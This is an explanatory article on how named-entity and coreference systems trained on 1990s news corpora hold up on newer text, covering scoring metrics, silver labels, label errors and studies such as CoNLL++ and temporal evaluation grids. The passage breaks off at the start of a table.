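# How language-processing systems built on older news text perform on newer text, and how model-generated labels are used to measure it

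## Old news corpora, new text and the two kinds of labels

Named entity recognition (NER) and coreference resolution are two standard tasks in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with written and spoken human language. NER marks the names in a text and sorts them into types such as person, organisation and place. Coreference resolution groups the expressions in a text that refer to the same thing, such as a name, a job title and a later "she" that all refer to one woman. A program that extracts facts from news stories to fill a database needs to do both.

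Programs learn these tasks from text that people have labelled by hand, and for English much of that text is news from the late 1980s and the 1990s. The people and companies in the news have changed since then. Whether programs built on the old text keep their accuracy on the new is harder to find out than it looks, because measuring accuracy takes labels and this morning's newspaper has none. Either someone labels it by hand, which is slow, or another program does, which brings in that program's mistakes. (Researchers also use "temporal robustness" for how well a language model handles dates and time expressions in questions, the property that Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025), in *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, test, and that is a separate matter from accuracy on newer text.)

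### How a few news collections became the standard

Plank (2016) argues in *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP* that newswire counts as normal language in this field mostly by "historical coincidence". The Penn Treebank, a collection of grammatically annotated Wall Street Journal text, appeared in the late 1980s and helped push the field from hand-built rules towards statistics. Because statistical methods need data and the treebank supplied it, the Journal became the default for one task after another. Plank suggests that if the field had started recently, social media might be the standard and newspaper headlines the "bad" language.

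In 2000, the news agency Reuters released another large collection for research, a year of its English stories. It contains about 810,000 stories, dated 20 August 1996 to 19 August 1997, according to *Reuters Corpora (RCV1, RCV2, TRC2)*, a page by NIST, the American standards institute that distributes the collection.

Old collections stay in use partly because annotating new text takes time, and as Plank points out, the text people annotate now may be very different from the text programs must process later. Researchers also need to compare systems, and a new system's score means little unless earlier systems have scores on the same test set. For this reason, *Improving Transfer Learning for Sequence Labeling Tasks* (2025) uses CoNLL-2003 for its NER experiments, and it describes CoNLL-2003 and OntoNotes as among the most extensively annotated sets. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity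 Recognition* (2026) still uses both with large language models.

### Names in Reuters stories, and the F1 score

CoNLL-2003 began as a competition. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder prepared English and German data for it, which they describe in *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*. The English data comes from the Reuters release, which runs into August 1997, but the labelled stories are all from 1996. Stories from ten days at the end of August were used for training and development (tuning a system's settings), and stories from December were used for the test. The training set has 946 articles and about 204,000 tokens (words and punctuation marks), and the test set has 231 articles and about 46,000 tokens. Annotators at the University of Antwerp marked persons, organisations, locations and a "miscellaneous" class that includes adjectives such as *Italian* and events such as the *1000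 Lakes Rally*.

Their example sentence is "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad." It has three names: *U.N.* is an organisation, *Ekeus* a person and *Baghdad* a location. Suppose a tagger labels *Baghdad* correctly, marks *U.N. official* as an organisation and misses *Ekeus*. A name counts only if it matches the hand-made label exactly, so the extra word *official* makes that answer wrong. One of the tagger's two predictions is right, which gives a precision of 50. It found one of the three names, which gives a recall of 33.3. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is

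F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 50 × 33.3 / 83.3 = 40.

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A tagger that marked only *Baghdad* would have a precision of 100 and a recall of 33.3. Its F1 would be 50, while an ordinary average would be 66.7. The best of the sixteen systems in the 2003 competition reached an F1 of 88.8 on the English test.

### References in the Wall Street Journal, and the coreference score

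OntoNotes plays the same role for coreference. *OntoNotes Release 5.0* (Weischedel, Palmer and colleagues, 2013) contains 2.9 million words of English, Chinese and Arabic from newswire, broadcasts, telephone calls and the web. Its annotations include grammar, word senses, names and coreference. *CoNLL-2012 Shared Task* (Pradhan, Moschitti and colleagues, 2012) used the fully annotated part, 1.6 million words in English, for a competition with fixed training, development and test portions. "CoNLL-2012" usually refers to this version of the corpus.

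The Wall Street Journal articles in OntoNotes come from the Penn Treebank. Marcus, Santorini and colleagues (1999) date them to 1989 in *Treebank-3*. According to the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes both collections, OntoNotes includes 1,728 of the treebank's 2,312 Journal files. The 1989 date applies only to these articles. OntoNotes also contains weblogs, which did not exist in 1989, and a translation of the New Testament, so a system trained on it has learned from text from different periods as well as different genres.

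Coreference systems also depend on this collection in ways that have little to do with vocabulary. *On Generalization in Coreference Resolution* (2021) points out that publicly released models have features of OntoNotes built in, such as each document's genre and who is speaking.

One of Pradhan and colleagues' examples is "She had a good suggestion and it was unanimously accepted by all." The annotation puts *a good suggestion* and *it* in one group. It puts *She* in a group only if the surrounding text mentions the woman again. Verbs can also be grouped. If a passage says that an economy *grew* and that *this growth* helped something else, *grew* and *this growth* go in the same group.

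Nobody has found a fully satisfactory way to score such groupings with a single number. Pradhan and colleagues took the plain average of three F1 scores. MUC (after the Message Understanding Conferences) counts links, B-cubed scores each expression, and CEAF (Constrained Entity Aligned F-measure) compares whole groups. An invented example shows how they differ. An article has three expressions that refer to a senator and two that refer to a judge, and a program wrongly puts one of the senator's expressions, a *he*, in the judge's group.

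- MUC needs two links to hold three expressions together and one link to hold two, so the correct grouping has three links. The program's grouping also has three, of which two are right. Precision, recall and F1 are all 66.7.
- B-cubed works out precision and recall for each expression from the overlap between its predicted group and its correct one. The misplaced *he* gets one third on both, since it matches only itself in a group of three. Averaged over all five expressions, both come to 73.3.
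- CEAF pairs each predicted group with at most one correct group. Here the two senator groups have five entries between them, four of which match, and the same goes for the judge. The score is 80.

The CoNLL score is the mean, 73.3. A single misplaced pronoun among five expressions produces this score, so the score is not the percentage of references that a program gets right. A five-point drop does not mean that the program gets five more references in every hundred wrong.

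### Why one system has two dates

Most current systems learn in two stages. In pre-training, a model learns from a large amount of unlabelled text, typically by predicting hidden words or the next word. In fine-tuning, it trains on a smaller labelled set for one task. A simple example is BERT-Tagger, a comparison system in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, which adds an output layer to the pre-trained language model BERT and fine-tunes it to label each token.

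Such a system has one date for its unlabelled text and another for its labelled text. In the CoNLL-2003 competition, the two were weeks apart. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder gave competitors 17 million tokens of unlabelled Reuters text from September 1996, dated between the training stories and the test stories, and challenged them to use it. Few did, and apart from help with capitalisation, the gains were around 5%. Pre-training has since made unlabelled text far more useful, and the gap between the two dates has grown. *A New Pair of GloVes* (2025) puts newly trained word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words and are learned from unlabelled text, into a name tagger. The tagger is still trained on the labelled examples from CoNLL-2003, and one of its tests is a modernised set with Reuters news from 2020.

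If a system of this kind misses the name of a new politician, the cause may be the old labels, or it may be that the unlabelled text ends before that politician became known. A model with recent pre-training and labels from 1996 may have been trained on text that contains the name thousands of times, but never on an example that labels it as a person. To tell the two effects apart, an experiment has to keep the date of either the labels or the unlabelled text fixed and vary the other.

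### Gold and silver labels

Gold labels, which people have made or checked and a study treats as correct, still contain errors. When two annotators independently marked coreference in OntoNotes newswire, Pradhan and colleagues measured their agreement at 80.9 on the MUC score. After an adjudicator settled the differences, one annotator scored 85.2 against the final version and the other 88.3. In a sample of 15,000 disagreements from the English text, annotator error accounted for 26% and genuine ambiguity for 25%. Adjudication catches much of the error, but it cannot remove the ambiguity of a pronoun that has more than one plausible reading. The CoNLL-2003 test labels also contain mistakes, and *CoNLL#* (2024) offers a corrected set.

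Silver labels are labels that a model, called the silver annotator, produces and a study uses in place of gold ones. An early case was TempEval-3, a competition in finding events and time expressions in text and working out their order. UzZaman, Llorens and colleagues (2012) set out the plan in *TEMPEVAL-3*. Earlier rounds had only about 50,000 tokens of labelled text, because this kind of annotation is slow to do by hand. The organisers took three systems from the previous round (TIPSem, TIPSem-B and TRIOS), retrained them on gold data and ran them over a large body of news.

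They then merged the three outputs, keeping everything that TIPSem, the best of the three systems, proposed and adding anything it had missed that both TRIOS and TIPSem-B proposed. This produced 666,309 tokens of silver training data, compared with about 95,000 tokens in the two existing gold collections.

UzZaman and colleagues had reason to think this might work, because the best systems for finding events and time expressions were already close to the level at which human annotators agree with each other. The case was much weaker for identifying the relations between those events and times, where systems in the previous round had removed less than 20% of a simple baseline's errors on most tasks. Silver labels are only as good as the system that produces them is at the particular task, and this annotation effort produced labels for both kinds of task.

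All of this silver data was for training. The plan was for humans to review a separate test set of about 20,000 tokens. If TIPSem regularly missed a type of event, systems trained on its output might miss it too, which would lower their scores on the gold test.

Silver labels in the test set have no such check. *Are Large Language Models Robust Coreference Resolvers?* (Le and Ritter, 2023) used them because its newer Journal articles, one set from the few years up to early 2019 and another from 2023, had no gold coreference labels. The silver annotator was a pre-trained model fine-tuned on OntoNotes, so a score on those articles measures agreement with that model. The system under test loses points when it is right and the annotator is wrong, and gains points when both make the same mistake. The annotator also learned the task from old text, so its accuracy may fall on new articles, which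 is the effect the test is meant to measure in other systems.

### Three ways for the text to change

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested on. If *x* is a piece of text and *y* is its correct label, the data has a joint distribution *P(x, y)*, and each of the three usual kinds of shift is a change in a different part of this distribution.

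A shift in the inputs changes *P(x)*, the distribution of texts, while the right label for each text stays the same. According to *CoNLL#*, 101 of the 231 documents in the CoNLL-2003 test set are sports reports. The inputs shift when a tagger trained on match results is applied to a newspaper's health pages, even if every annotator would label both by the same rules. They also shift when a tagger trained on text from 1996 is applied to text that names companies founded in 2010.

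A shift in label frequencies changes *P(y)* but not the kind of text that goes with each label. In CoNLL-2003, for example, organisations make up 22.6% of the names in the development set, from late August 1996, and 29.4% of those in the test set, from December. A tagger that favours the more common type in doubtful cases applies August's frequencies to December's text. This is probably not a pure example, since a different mix of stories would also change the wording around the names.

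A shift in the relation between input and label changes *P(y | x)*, so the same text now has a different correct label. In 1989 a headline such as "Amazon under threat" was almost certainly about a place, but today it may well be about a company. Different labelling rules can have the same effect even when the text is from the same period. CoNLL-2003 labels *Italian* as a miscellaneous name, whereas OntoNotes has 18 types, including one for nationalities and religious and political groups. A tagger trained on one corpus and scored on the other loses points for following the rules it learned.

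More unlabelled text from recent years may help a model with unfamiliar names, but it contains no information about changes to the annotation rules.

Differences other than age also affect accuracy. Plank trained a part-of-speech tagger, which sorts words into nouns, verbs and so on, on Journal text. The best version labelled 97.9% of words correctly on other Journal text, 92.3% on one sample of Twitter posts and 67.2% on another. About half the words in the second Twitter sample were absent from the training text, compared with 28% in the first. Two sets of newspaper articles can differ in the same way. If the newer set also comes from another outlet, or has fewer football scores in it, part of any drop in accuracy is due to that difference rather than to the years between them.

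## Name taggers trained on 1996 news, tested on news from 2020

In *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, Liu and Ritter (2023) labelled news from 2020 by hand, following the original CoNLL-2003 rules, and used it to test 21 taggers trained on the 1996 stories. The worst affected lost a fifth of its score on the new articles, while several of the strongest lost nothing. Liu and Ritter attribute most of the losses to the age of the unlabelled text used in pre-training. The scores are convincing, but the evidence for that explanation is weaker than their conclusion suggests.

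### A 2020 copy of the 1996 test set

To isolate the effect of age, Liu and Ritter built a new test set that resembled the old one in everything but date. Almost all of the old test articles were from 5 to 7 December 1996, so they collected Reuters articles from 5 to 7 December 2020 from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They split the text with the tokenizer from the 2003 competition and drew articles at random to match the length of the original test set (46,587 tokens, against 46,435 in the original). They called the result CoNLL++. Rücker and Akbik (2023) point out in *CleanCoNLL* that a corrected version of the 1996 test set has the same name, so a published score "on CoNLL++" may refer to the 1996 articles.

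The labels are gold, meaning that people assigned them. The first author labelled 96.1% of the articles and the second labelled 50.0%. Where both labelled an article, the first author's labels are used. Two people working decades later might read the rules differently from the original annotators in Antwerp, which would change the relation between text and label. To check for this, Liu and Ritter mixed old test articles in with the new ones they were labelling. Their labels for the old articles scored an F1 of 95.46 against the original labels, while the second author's labels scored 96.23 against the first author's. They therefore disagreed with the Antwerp annotators only slightly more than with each other, which suggests that they read the rules in much the same way.

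The 2020 test set was not matched to the old one by type of article. In the old set, 71 of the 231 articles are tables, mostly of sports results, and they hold about 46% of all the names. One of them, a bookmaker's list of odds for a match between Real Madrid and Barcelona, has 59 names, 34 of them people. The 2020 set has fewer names than the old set (4,007 against 5,648), and its sentences are almost twice as long on average (23.6 tokens against 12.7). These differences in the inputs are unrelated to the appearance of new politicians or companies.

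The tables probably have little effect on the comparison. Liu and Ritter report that removing them did not affect their results, and *CoNLL#*, which sorts the old test articles by format and subject, gives a reason. LUKE, the best of the taggers in both papers, scores 93.6 on ordinary prose and 94.3 on tables. Subject makes a bigger difference, with LUKE scoring 95.9 on sport but 89.2 on business news, which has many obscure company names and ambiguous acronyms. Drawing articles at random from three days in 2020 does not keep the share of business news constant, so subject could still explain some of the difference in scores between the two test sets.

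None of the 21 taggers was pre-trained on text from December 2020, so the new articles were not in their training data. The articles may be in the training data of models pre-trained on later web crawls.

### Which taggers lose accuracy

Liu and Ritter tuned the taggers on the 1996 development set and averaged the scores over five runs in most cases. They measured the loss as a percentage of the old score:

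ΔF1 = 100 × (F1 on CoNLL++ − F1 on CoNLL-2003) / F1 on CoNLL-2003

For the tagger with the largest loss, BiLSTM-CRF, this is 100 × (72.57 − 91.00) / 91.00 = −20.25%. The table gives a selection. Where the dates of the pre-training text are unknown, it lists the year the collection was published.

| Tagger | Latest pre-training text | F1, 1996 articles | F1, 2020 articles | ΔF1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
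| BiLSTM-CRF | 2014 | 91.00 | 72.57 | −20.25% |
| Stanford NLP | none | 88.28 | 76.58 | −13.25% |
| ELMo | 2011 | 92.36 | 87.08 | −5.72% |
| Flair | 2014 | 92.46 | 87.31 | −5.57% |
| BERT-Large | 2018 | 91.77 | 89.93 | −2.01% |
| T5-Large | 2019 | 91.93 | 91.39 | −0.59% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 2019 | 92.71 | 93.30 | +0.64% |
| LUKE | 2019 | 94.25 | 95.29 | +1.10% |

The Stanford tagger dates from 2005 and relies on hand-designed features such as capital letters and word endings. BiLSTM-CRF reads a sentence word by word in both directions and starts from GloVe, which gives a word the same vector wherever it occurs. ELMo and Flair also read in sequence, but their vector for a word changes with the context. The models in the last four rows are transformers, networks that can use every other word in the passage directly when representing a word.

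Scores on the 1996 articles, the standard benchmark, are a poor guide to scores on the 2020 articles. Flair scores slightly higher than the smaller version of RoBERTa on the 1996 articles (92.46 to 92.08) but almost six points lower on the 2020 articles (87.31 to 93.13). Liu and Ritter note that Agarwal and Nenkova had already found no decline in RoBERTa taggers on tweets from 2014 to 2019.

Larger models usually lose less. T5 goes from −2.90% with 60 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to +0.67% with 3 billion, BERT from −3.99% to −2.01% when its size triples, and ALBERT from −3.61% for the smallest version to −2.22% for the largest. RoBERTa is the exception, at +1.14% for the small version and +0.64% for the large one, though the large one still scores slightly higher on the new articles. The benefit of size may not extend to much longer gaps in time. In *Language Models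 Lack Temporal Generalization and Bigger is Not Better* (2025), a multilingual model pre-trained on 2.5 terabytes of text does considerably worse on Early Modern Dutch than a specialised model pre-trained on 6 gigabytes.

The amount of labelled text matters much more for Flair than for RoBERTa. Flair's score drops 8.96% on the new articles when it is trained on a tenth of the 1996 training examples, and 5.57% when it is trained on all of them. The small RoBERTa shows no loss even with a tenth, and its score of 88.49 on the 2020 articles is then higher than Flair's with the full training set.

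Liu and Ritter also list architecture as a factor, and transformers clearly do better than the rest. But their comparison of BERT and RoBERTa does not isolate the effect of architecture. RoBERTa has essentially the same design as BERT, but it was trained with a different recipe and on far more text, including web news from 2016 to 2019. The small versions of the two models are about the same size, yet BERT loses 3.99% while RoBERTa gains 1.14%. Most of that difference must come from the pre-training, whether from the amount of text, the kind of text or its date.

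Three of the older taggers use GloVe vectors from the same period, yet they lose 20.25%, 15.09% and 6.52%, so the date of the pre-training text cannot explain the differences among them. Liu and Ritter took the code for the three from different public repositories, so the differences must come from the design of the taggers or the quality of the code. The 20% figure is therefore not a sound estimate of the effect of a 24-year gap.

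### Overfitting through test reuse

Researchers have compared taggers on the same 231 articles for about twenty years. If they keep the designs that score well and drop the others, some of the designs they keep will just happen to suit those articles. Scores on the old test set would then overstate how good the taggers are, and would fall on any fresh test set, even one from 1996. This is called adaptive overfitting, and in a test on 2020 news it would look just like an effect of age.

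Liu and Ritter checked in two ways whether part of the progress on the old test set was an illusion. They first plotted each tagger's score on the 2020 articles against its score on the old ones and fitted a straight line. An illusion of this kind should make a one-point gain on the old articles bring less than one point on the new ones, which would put the slope below 1, but the slope is 2.729.

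Leaving out the three taggers that score lowest on the new articles still gives a slope of about 2.0, so the result does not depend on a few bad taggers. However, the old score predicts the new one only loosely, as the line accounts for only about 54% of the variation in the new scores.

A slope above 1 shows that progress on the old test set came with real progress on new text, but it does not rule out overfitting. The taggers that score high on the old test set are mostly recent ones, which were also pre-trained on the newest text, and this may help them on articles from 2020. That help could push the slope well above 1 even if some of the gains on the old test set were spurious.

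The other check avoids this problem because all of its text is from 1996. Liu and Ritter pooled the CoNLL-2003 articles and randomly redivided them into training, development and test sets of the original sizes, calling the result CoNLL-2003′. A tagger whose design had overfitted to the old test articles should do worse on the new test set. Of the 17 taggers, 15 did better, and the average change was a gain of about 1.5%. SciBERT, which was trained on scientific papers, fell by 0.09%. XLM-RoBERTa fell by 1.52%, but its scores had a standard deviation of 9.42, which a single failed run among five would produce.

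Scores are likely to be higher on the re-split data even if some overfitting exists. A random split puts August and December stories in both the training and test sets, so more of the test names also appear in training. It also spreads wrong labels, which are unusually common in the original test articles, across all three sets. Liu and Ritter point out that they had the resources for only one re-split, which may have been an easy one.

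So about a point of overfitting could have gone unnoticed, but not an effect large enough to cause the big losses. BiLSTM-CRF gained 2.5% on the reshuffled articles and lost 20% on the ones from 2020.

### Label errors and the ceiling on old scores

Errors in the old labels also complicate the comparison. A tagger that labels every name correctly still loses points wherever the official label is wrong, so it can't get a perfect score. Liu and Ritter's labels scored only 95.46 against the original ones, and the best automatic tagger at the time scored 94.60.

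Rücker and Akbik show how much of the remaining error is due to wrong labels. They linked names in the corpus to Wikipedia pages and used the pages to determine each name's type. The original corpus labels William Hill as a person, for example, although the text refers to the betting company. They then trained taggers on most of the corpus, used them to predict the labels in the rest, and checked every disagreement by hand. They corrected 7.0% of the labels in the corpus and 9.4% of those in the test set.

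Rücker and Akbik also examined 100 supposed errors by FLERT, a strong transformer tagger, on the original corpus. The tagger was right and the label was wrong in 47 of them, compared with 6 on their corrected version. The same two people who made the corrections judged these cases, which Rücker and Akbik acknowledge is not ideal.

Some of the changes reflect different labelling rules more than errors. Under the original guidelines, a country's name is a location even when it refers to the national football team. Rücker and Akbik label such names as organisations, while *CoNLL#* keeps the original rule. *CoNLL#* also fixes test sentences that had been split in the wrong place, such as one that ended in the middle of "National Basketball Association". LUKE's score rises from 94.44 on the original test set to 97.10 on the *CoNLL#* version, although it learned from the uncorrected training labels.

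Such a ceiling could make the slope in Liu and Ritter's plot steeper. It compresses the best taggers' scores on the old test set, so a real difference of three points between two of them might appear as only one. The full difference would appear on a set with cleaner labels, and the line would be steep even if the articles in both sets were equally old.

Rücker and Akbik ran four taggers on several versions of the same 1996 text, so their scores give a rough idea of how strong this effect is. A line fitted to the scores on the original and the fully corrected labels has a slope of about 2.5, nearly as steep as Liu and Ritter's, even though the articles are the same. But in that comparison the taggers were also trained on corrected labels. Rücker and Akbik tested the same four on an earlier version with corrections to the test labels only, and there the slope is about 1.25. That version is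 closer to Liu and Ritter's set-up, in which every tagger was trained on the uncorrected labels.

Four taggers with original scores little more than a point apart are weak evidence. Still, the ceiling probably accounts for only a small part of the 2.729, because most of Liu and Ritter's taggers score between 87 and 92 on the old articles, some way below the ceiling. A ceiling also does not explain why Flair scores higher than the small RoBERTa on one test set and nearly six points lower on the other.

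The limit that label errors put on scores matters more for the best taggers. LUKE scores 94.25 on the 1996 articles with the original labels and about 97 with corrected ones. Its score of 95.29 on the 2020 articles is about one point above the first figure but nearly two points below the second. The 2020 labels also contain errors, as the two authors' agreement of 96.23 implies, and nobody knows what LUKE would score if they were corrected. Liu and Ritter accurately report "no evidence of performance degradation" for the best taggers, but the small gains in the table are not evidence of improvement and could hide a small decline.

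### The date of the pre-training text

With large-scale overfitting ruled out, Liu and Ritter conclude that the main cause is "temporal drift", the distance in time between the pre-training text and the test articles. This is plausible because recent pre-training text would contain many of the names that are new since 1996, and taggers may miss more of the names they haven't seen. Even within the 1996 test set, according to *CoNLL#*, LUKE finds 96.9% of the names that also occur in the training data and only 91.9% of the others.

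To test the idea, Liu and Ritter trained the taggers on the same 1996 labels but changed the unlabelled text used for pre-training. The original versions of ELMo and Flair were pre-trained on news from about 2007 to 2011. The new versions were pre-trained on a billion tokens of news from 2016 to 2019.

| Tagger | Pre-training news | F1, 1996 articles | F1, 2020 articles | ΔF1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
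| ELMo | 2007–2011 | 92.36 | 87.08 | −5.72% |
| ELMo | 2016–2019 | 92.11 | 90.79 | −1.43% |
| Flair | 2007–2011 | 92.46 | 87.31 | −5.57% |
| Flair | 2016–2019 | 90.91 | 88.46 | −2.69% |
| Pooled Flair | 2007–2011 | 93.15 | 88.82 | −4.65% |
| Pooled Flair | 2016–2019 | 92.98 | 89.73 | −3.50% |

ELMo's results are the best evidence for their explanation. It gains 3.7 points on the 2020 articles, far more than the variation between runs, and its score on the old ones barely drops.

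Flair's percentage loss roughly halves, but this overstates how much the update helps it tag today's news. Its score on the new articles rises by only 1.15 points, while its score on the old ones falls by 1.55, so more than half of the narrowing of the gap comes from Flair getting worse at 1996 news. If its score on the old articles had stayed at 92.46, the loss would have been 4.3% instead of 2.69%. The drop on old articles could be an effect of time, since the newer text is further from 1996. It could also mean that this sample of news was less suitable for training Flair, because the two collections differ in their sources as well as their dates.

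Pre-training RoBERTa from scratch would have taken too much compute, so Liu and Ritter continued pre-training the finished small model on news instead. They made a separate version for each year from 2007 to 2019, using the same number of tokens each time, and then trained all thirteen versions on the 1996 labels. They report a correlation of 0.55 between the year of the news and ΔF1, which they interpret as a moderate sign of drift.

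The scores behind that number are less persuasive. All thirteen changes are positive, from +0.76% for 2012 to +1.58% for 2019, so there is no drop to explain. The correlation also depends heavily on the final year, 2019. Recalculated from the published scores, it is 0.54 with that year and 0.32 without it, and with twelve data points a correlation of 0.32 occurs by chance about three times in ten. Part of the trend again comes from falling scores on the old articles. For the 2020 articles alone, the correlation between score and year is about 0.36, or 0.08 without 2019.

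The design also made an effect hard to find, because RoBERTa's original pre-training already included news from September 2016 to February 2019. Further training on news from 2007 does not erase this, so the "2007" version retains what it learned from recent news. Without any further training on news, the small RoBERTa scores 93.13 on the 2020 articles, higher than every version except the one for 2019.

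A later experiment with GloVe vectors gives no clear support either. *A New Pair of GloVes* compares vectors from 2014 and 2024 on Liu and Ritter's modernised test set. With 50 numbers per word, the newer vectors raise the score from 81.58 to 83.64. With 100, they lower it from 84.40 to 83.53, and with 200 or 300, the scores differ by less than 0.2. The paper describes this as a clear advantage for the newer vectors, but only the 50-number vectors show one.

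However, about 74% of the training text for the 2024 vectors is newswire from 1994 to 2010, which the researchers included twice to balance the growth of Wikipedia. Another set of vectors, trained on 220 billion tokens of mostly web text running up to 2023, scores 85.14, the best result in the comparison. Its training text was far larger and of a different kind, so its lead of about a point over the 2014 vectors cannot be attributed to recency alone. The date clearly matters in some cases. For example, the tagger with the 2024 vectors recognises *COVID-19* as a name, while the one with the 2014 vectors does not.

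Newer pre-training text therefore helps some taggers on newer news, and it helps ELMo a lot, but it does not account for most of the spread among the 21 taggers. ELMo pre-trained on news up to 2019 still scores more than two points below the small RoBERTa on the 2020 articles, and Liu and Ritter accept that other ingredients, such as architecture, are also necessary.

### Recent newswire from other parts of the world

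Results on one agency's articles from three days in December may not carry over to other recent news. For *Do "English" Named Entity Recognizers Work Well on Global Englishes?*, Shan, Bauer and colleagues (2024) collected 1,075 English articles from Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Middle East and indigenous communities in Oceania and Canada. The articles date from 2023, according to *A New Pair of GloVes*. A RoBERTa tagger trained on CoNLL-2003 scores 92.54 on the old test set and 83.29 on these articles. Stanford's CoreNLP, an older tagger without a neural network, falls from 89.27 to 70.47.

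This is a loss of nine points, whereas the same type of tagger lost nothing on Reuters news from 2020. To test whether the age of the training data caused the loss, Shan and colleagues added Liu and Ritter's 2020 articles to the training data, and the score rose to 84.57. When they instead added articles from their own collection, it rose to 90.10.

The training part of their collection is about ten times as large as the 2020 set, so the amount of text could be part of the reason. A further test on the Asian articles suggests that it is not the main reason. A tagger trained on CoNLL-2003 plus text from every region except Asia scores 88.51 on these articles, while one trained on CoNLL-2003 plus only Asian text scores 90.36 with a third less text.

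A tagger trained on local data learns local names, but it also learns the labelling habits of the annotators. Shan and colleagues labelled nine types of name and merged them into the four of CoNLL-2003 for the comparison. A tagger trained only on their articles scores 94.88 for persons on the old CoNLL test set, but 63.07 for organisations. Annotators seldom disagree about whether something is a person's name but have much more room to disagree about organisations, so different labelling rules probably explain part of the gap.

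The 1996 labels also cause errors on the newer articles. CoNLL-2003 marks *US$* and *A$* as miscellaneous names but leaves the yen and the zloty unmarked. Taggers trained on it miss hundreds of mentions of rupees, baht and riyals in the newer articles. Shan and colleagues attribute these misses to the inconsistent 1996 labels, which more recent pre-training text would not correct.

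## Four tasks scored on every pair of training and test years

Liu and Ritter trained all their taggers on 1996 labels, so their results cannot show how much newer labels would have improved the taggers' scores on the 2020 articles. In *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, Agarwal and Nenkova (2022) varied the dates of both the training labels and the test data. They found that a model trained on old labels often scores as well on newer text as on older text, and sometimes better, but that the same model almost always scores higher on the newer text when trained on recent labels. A stable score is therefore poor evidence that old training data is still good enough.

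### Reading the grid by column and by row

Agarwal and Nenkova split each of four datasets into six periods with equal amounts of text. They trained one model on each of the first five periods and tested it on every later period. They trained each model only on its own period, because adding the earlier periods would have made the later training sets larger as well as newer. The grid below shows the F1 scores of their RoBERTa name taggers on tweets, averaged over three runs.

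| Test year | Trained on 2014 | Trained on 2015 | Trained on 2016 | Trained on 2017 | Trained on 2018 | Newest minus oldest labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 67.48 | | | | | |
| 2016 | 69.41 | 72.02 | | | | +2.61 |
| 2017 | 68.30 | 70.53 | 70.29 | | | +1.99 |
| 2018 | 67.82 | 68.33 | 69.29 | 68.60 | | +0.78 |
| 2019 | 77.79 | 78.33 | 78.89 | 78.28 | 79.99 | +2.20 |

Each training-year column shows one fixed model's scores on progressively newer test tweets. The 2014 model scores 67.48 on the 2015 tweets and 77.79 on the 2019 tweets. That change reflects both the growing age of the labels and anything else that makes one year's tweets easier or harder than another's.

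Along a row, the test tweets stay the same and only the training year changes. On the 2019 tweets, the model trained on 2018 scores 79.99 and the one trained on 2014 scores 77.79. The difference of 2.20 points, shown in the last column, is the staleness cost, and it cannot come from the difficulty of the 2019 tweets, because both models face the same ones. (*Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (2021) also fixes the test set, and compares older training data with data from the test period itself.)

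Each of Liu and Ritter's taggers gives a single column of results, with two test dates. Liu and Ritter list Agarwal and Nenkova among researchers who found that performance falls as the time between training and test data grows. Performance follows that pattern in the rows of this grid, but not in the RoBERTa columns.

Most earlier studies tested on only one period, usually the latest. Agarwal and Nenkova point out that this design cannot show whether a fixed model gets worse over time, and that one unusual test year can distort the result. They ran into the second problem when they continued pre-training their models on newer tweets. The method seemed to work well on the 2019 tweets alone, but its effect was inconsistent across all the test years.

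To summarise a grid, they use two averages. If S(a, b) is the score of the model trained on period a and tested on period b, then

deterioration score = average of S(a, b) − S(a, a + 1), for every b later than a + 1

adaptation score = average of S(a, b) − S(1, b), for every a later than period 1

The deterioration score compares each model with its own earliest test, and the adaptation score compares it with the oldest model on the same test. With six periods, both are averages of ten differences. In the grid above, the differences for the deterioration score are:

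- 2014 model: +1.93, +0.82, +0.34, +10.31
- 2015 model: −1.49, −3.69, +6.31
- 2016 model: −1.00, +8.60
- 2017 model: +9.68

They add up to 31.81, so the deterioration score is 3.2. Despite the name, a positive score means that the models improved. The adaptation score is 1.4, and all ten of the differences behind it are positive. (Agarwal and Nenkova also give versions that compare each period with the one just before it.)

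The grid has no scores for a model on its own training year, because 2,000 tweets a year are too few to divide into training, development and test sets. It therefore doesn't measure any loss in the first year after training. The newer corpus described in *Named Entity Recognition in Twitter* (Ushio, Neves and colleagues, 2022) suggests that there can be one. A large RoBERTa tagger in that paper scores 65.7 on tweets from its training year and 64.8 on tweets from the following year.

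### Tweets, newspaper text and product reviews

Rijhwani and Preoţiuc-Pietro (2020) built the tweet corpus for *Temporally-Informed Analysis of Named Entity Recognition*. It has 2,000 English tweets from each year from 2014 to 2019. The tweets come from half a dozen English-speaking countries and were posted by news organisations and by individuals such as musicians and journalists. Two annotators marked the persons, organisations and locations in each tweet, and they agreed completely on 78.3% of the tweets. Where they disagreed, the corpus uses the labels of the annotator who did better on a set of check questions.

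Agarwal and Nenkova took the other three datasets from text that already came with usable labels:

- **Truecasing** means restoring capital letters. Given "yesterday the mets lost in chicago", a program should capitalise *Yesterday*, *Mets* and *Chicago*. The data is 10,000 *New York Times* sentences a year from 1987 to 2004, and the newspaper's own capitals are the right answers.
- **Section classification** uses the first 50 words of *New York Times* articles from the same years. The program has to choose among eight sections, such as Arts, Business and Sports, and the newspaper's records supply the answers. Agarwal and Nenkova call this task domain classification.
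- **Sentiment classification** uses Amazon product reviews from 2001 to 2018. A review with four or five stars counts as positive and any other as negative, and the F1 score is for the negative reviews.

Each period in these three datasets covers three years. Only truecasing and section classification use newspaper text, and only the tweets have labels that annotators made for the task. No model produced the other labels, so they are not silver, but nobody made them to fixed guidelines either. Agarwal and Nenkova chose tasks whose right answers should not depend on time. That assumption looks least safe for section classification, because a newspaper could move its technology stories to another section, which would change the right label for the same kind of story.

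### A change in score is not a staleness cost

The table compares two RoBERTa models for each task. The old model was trained on labels from the first period, and the recent model was trained on labels from the second-to-last period.

| Task | Old model, earliest test | Old model, latest test | Recent model, latest test | Change in old model's score | Staleness cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
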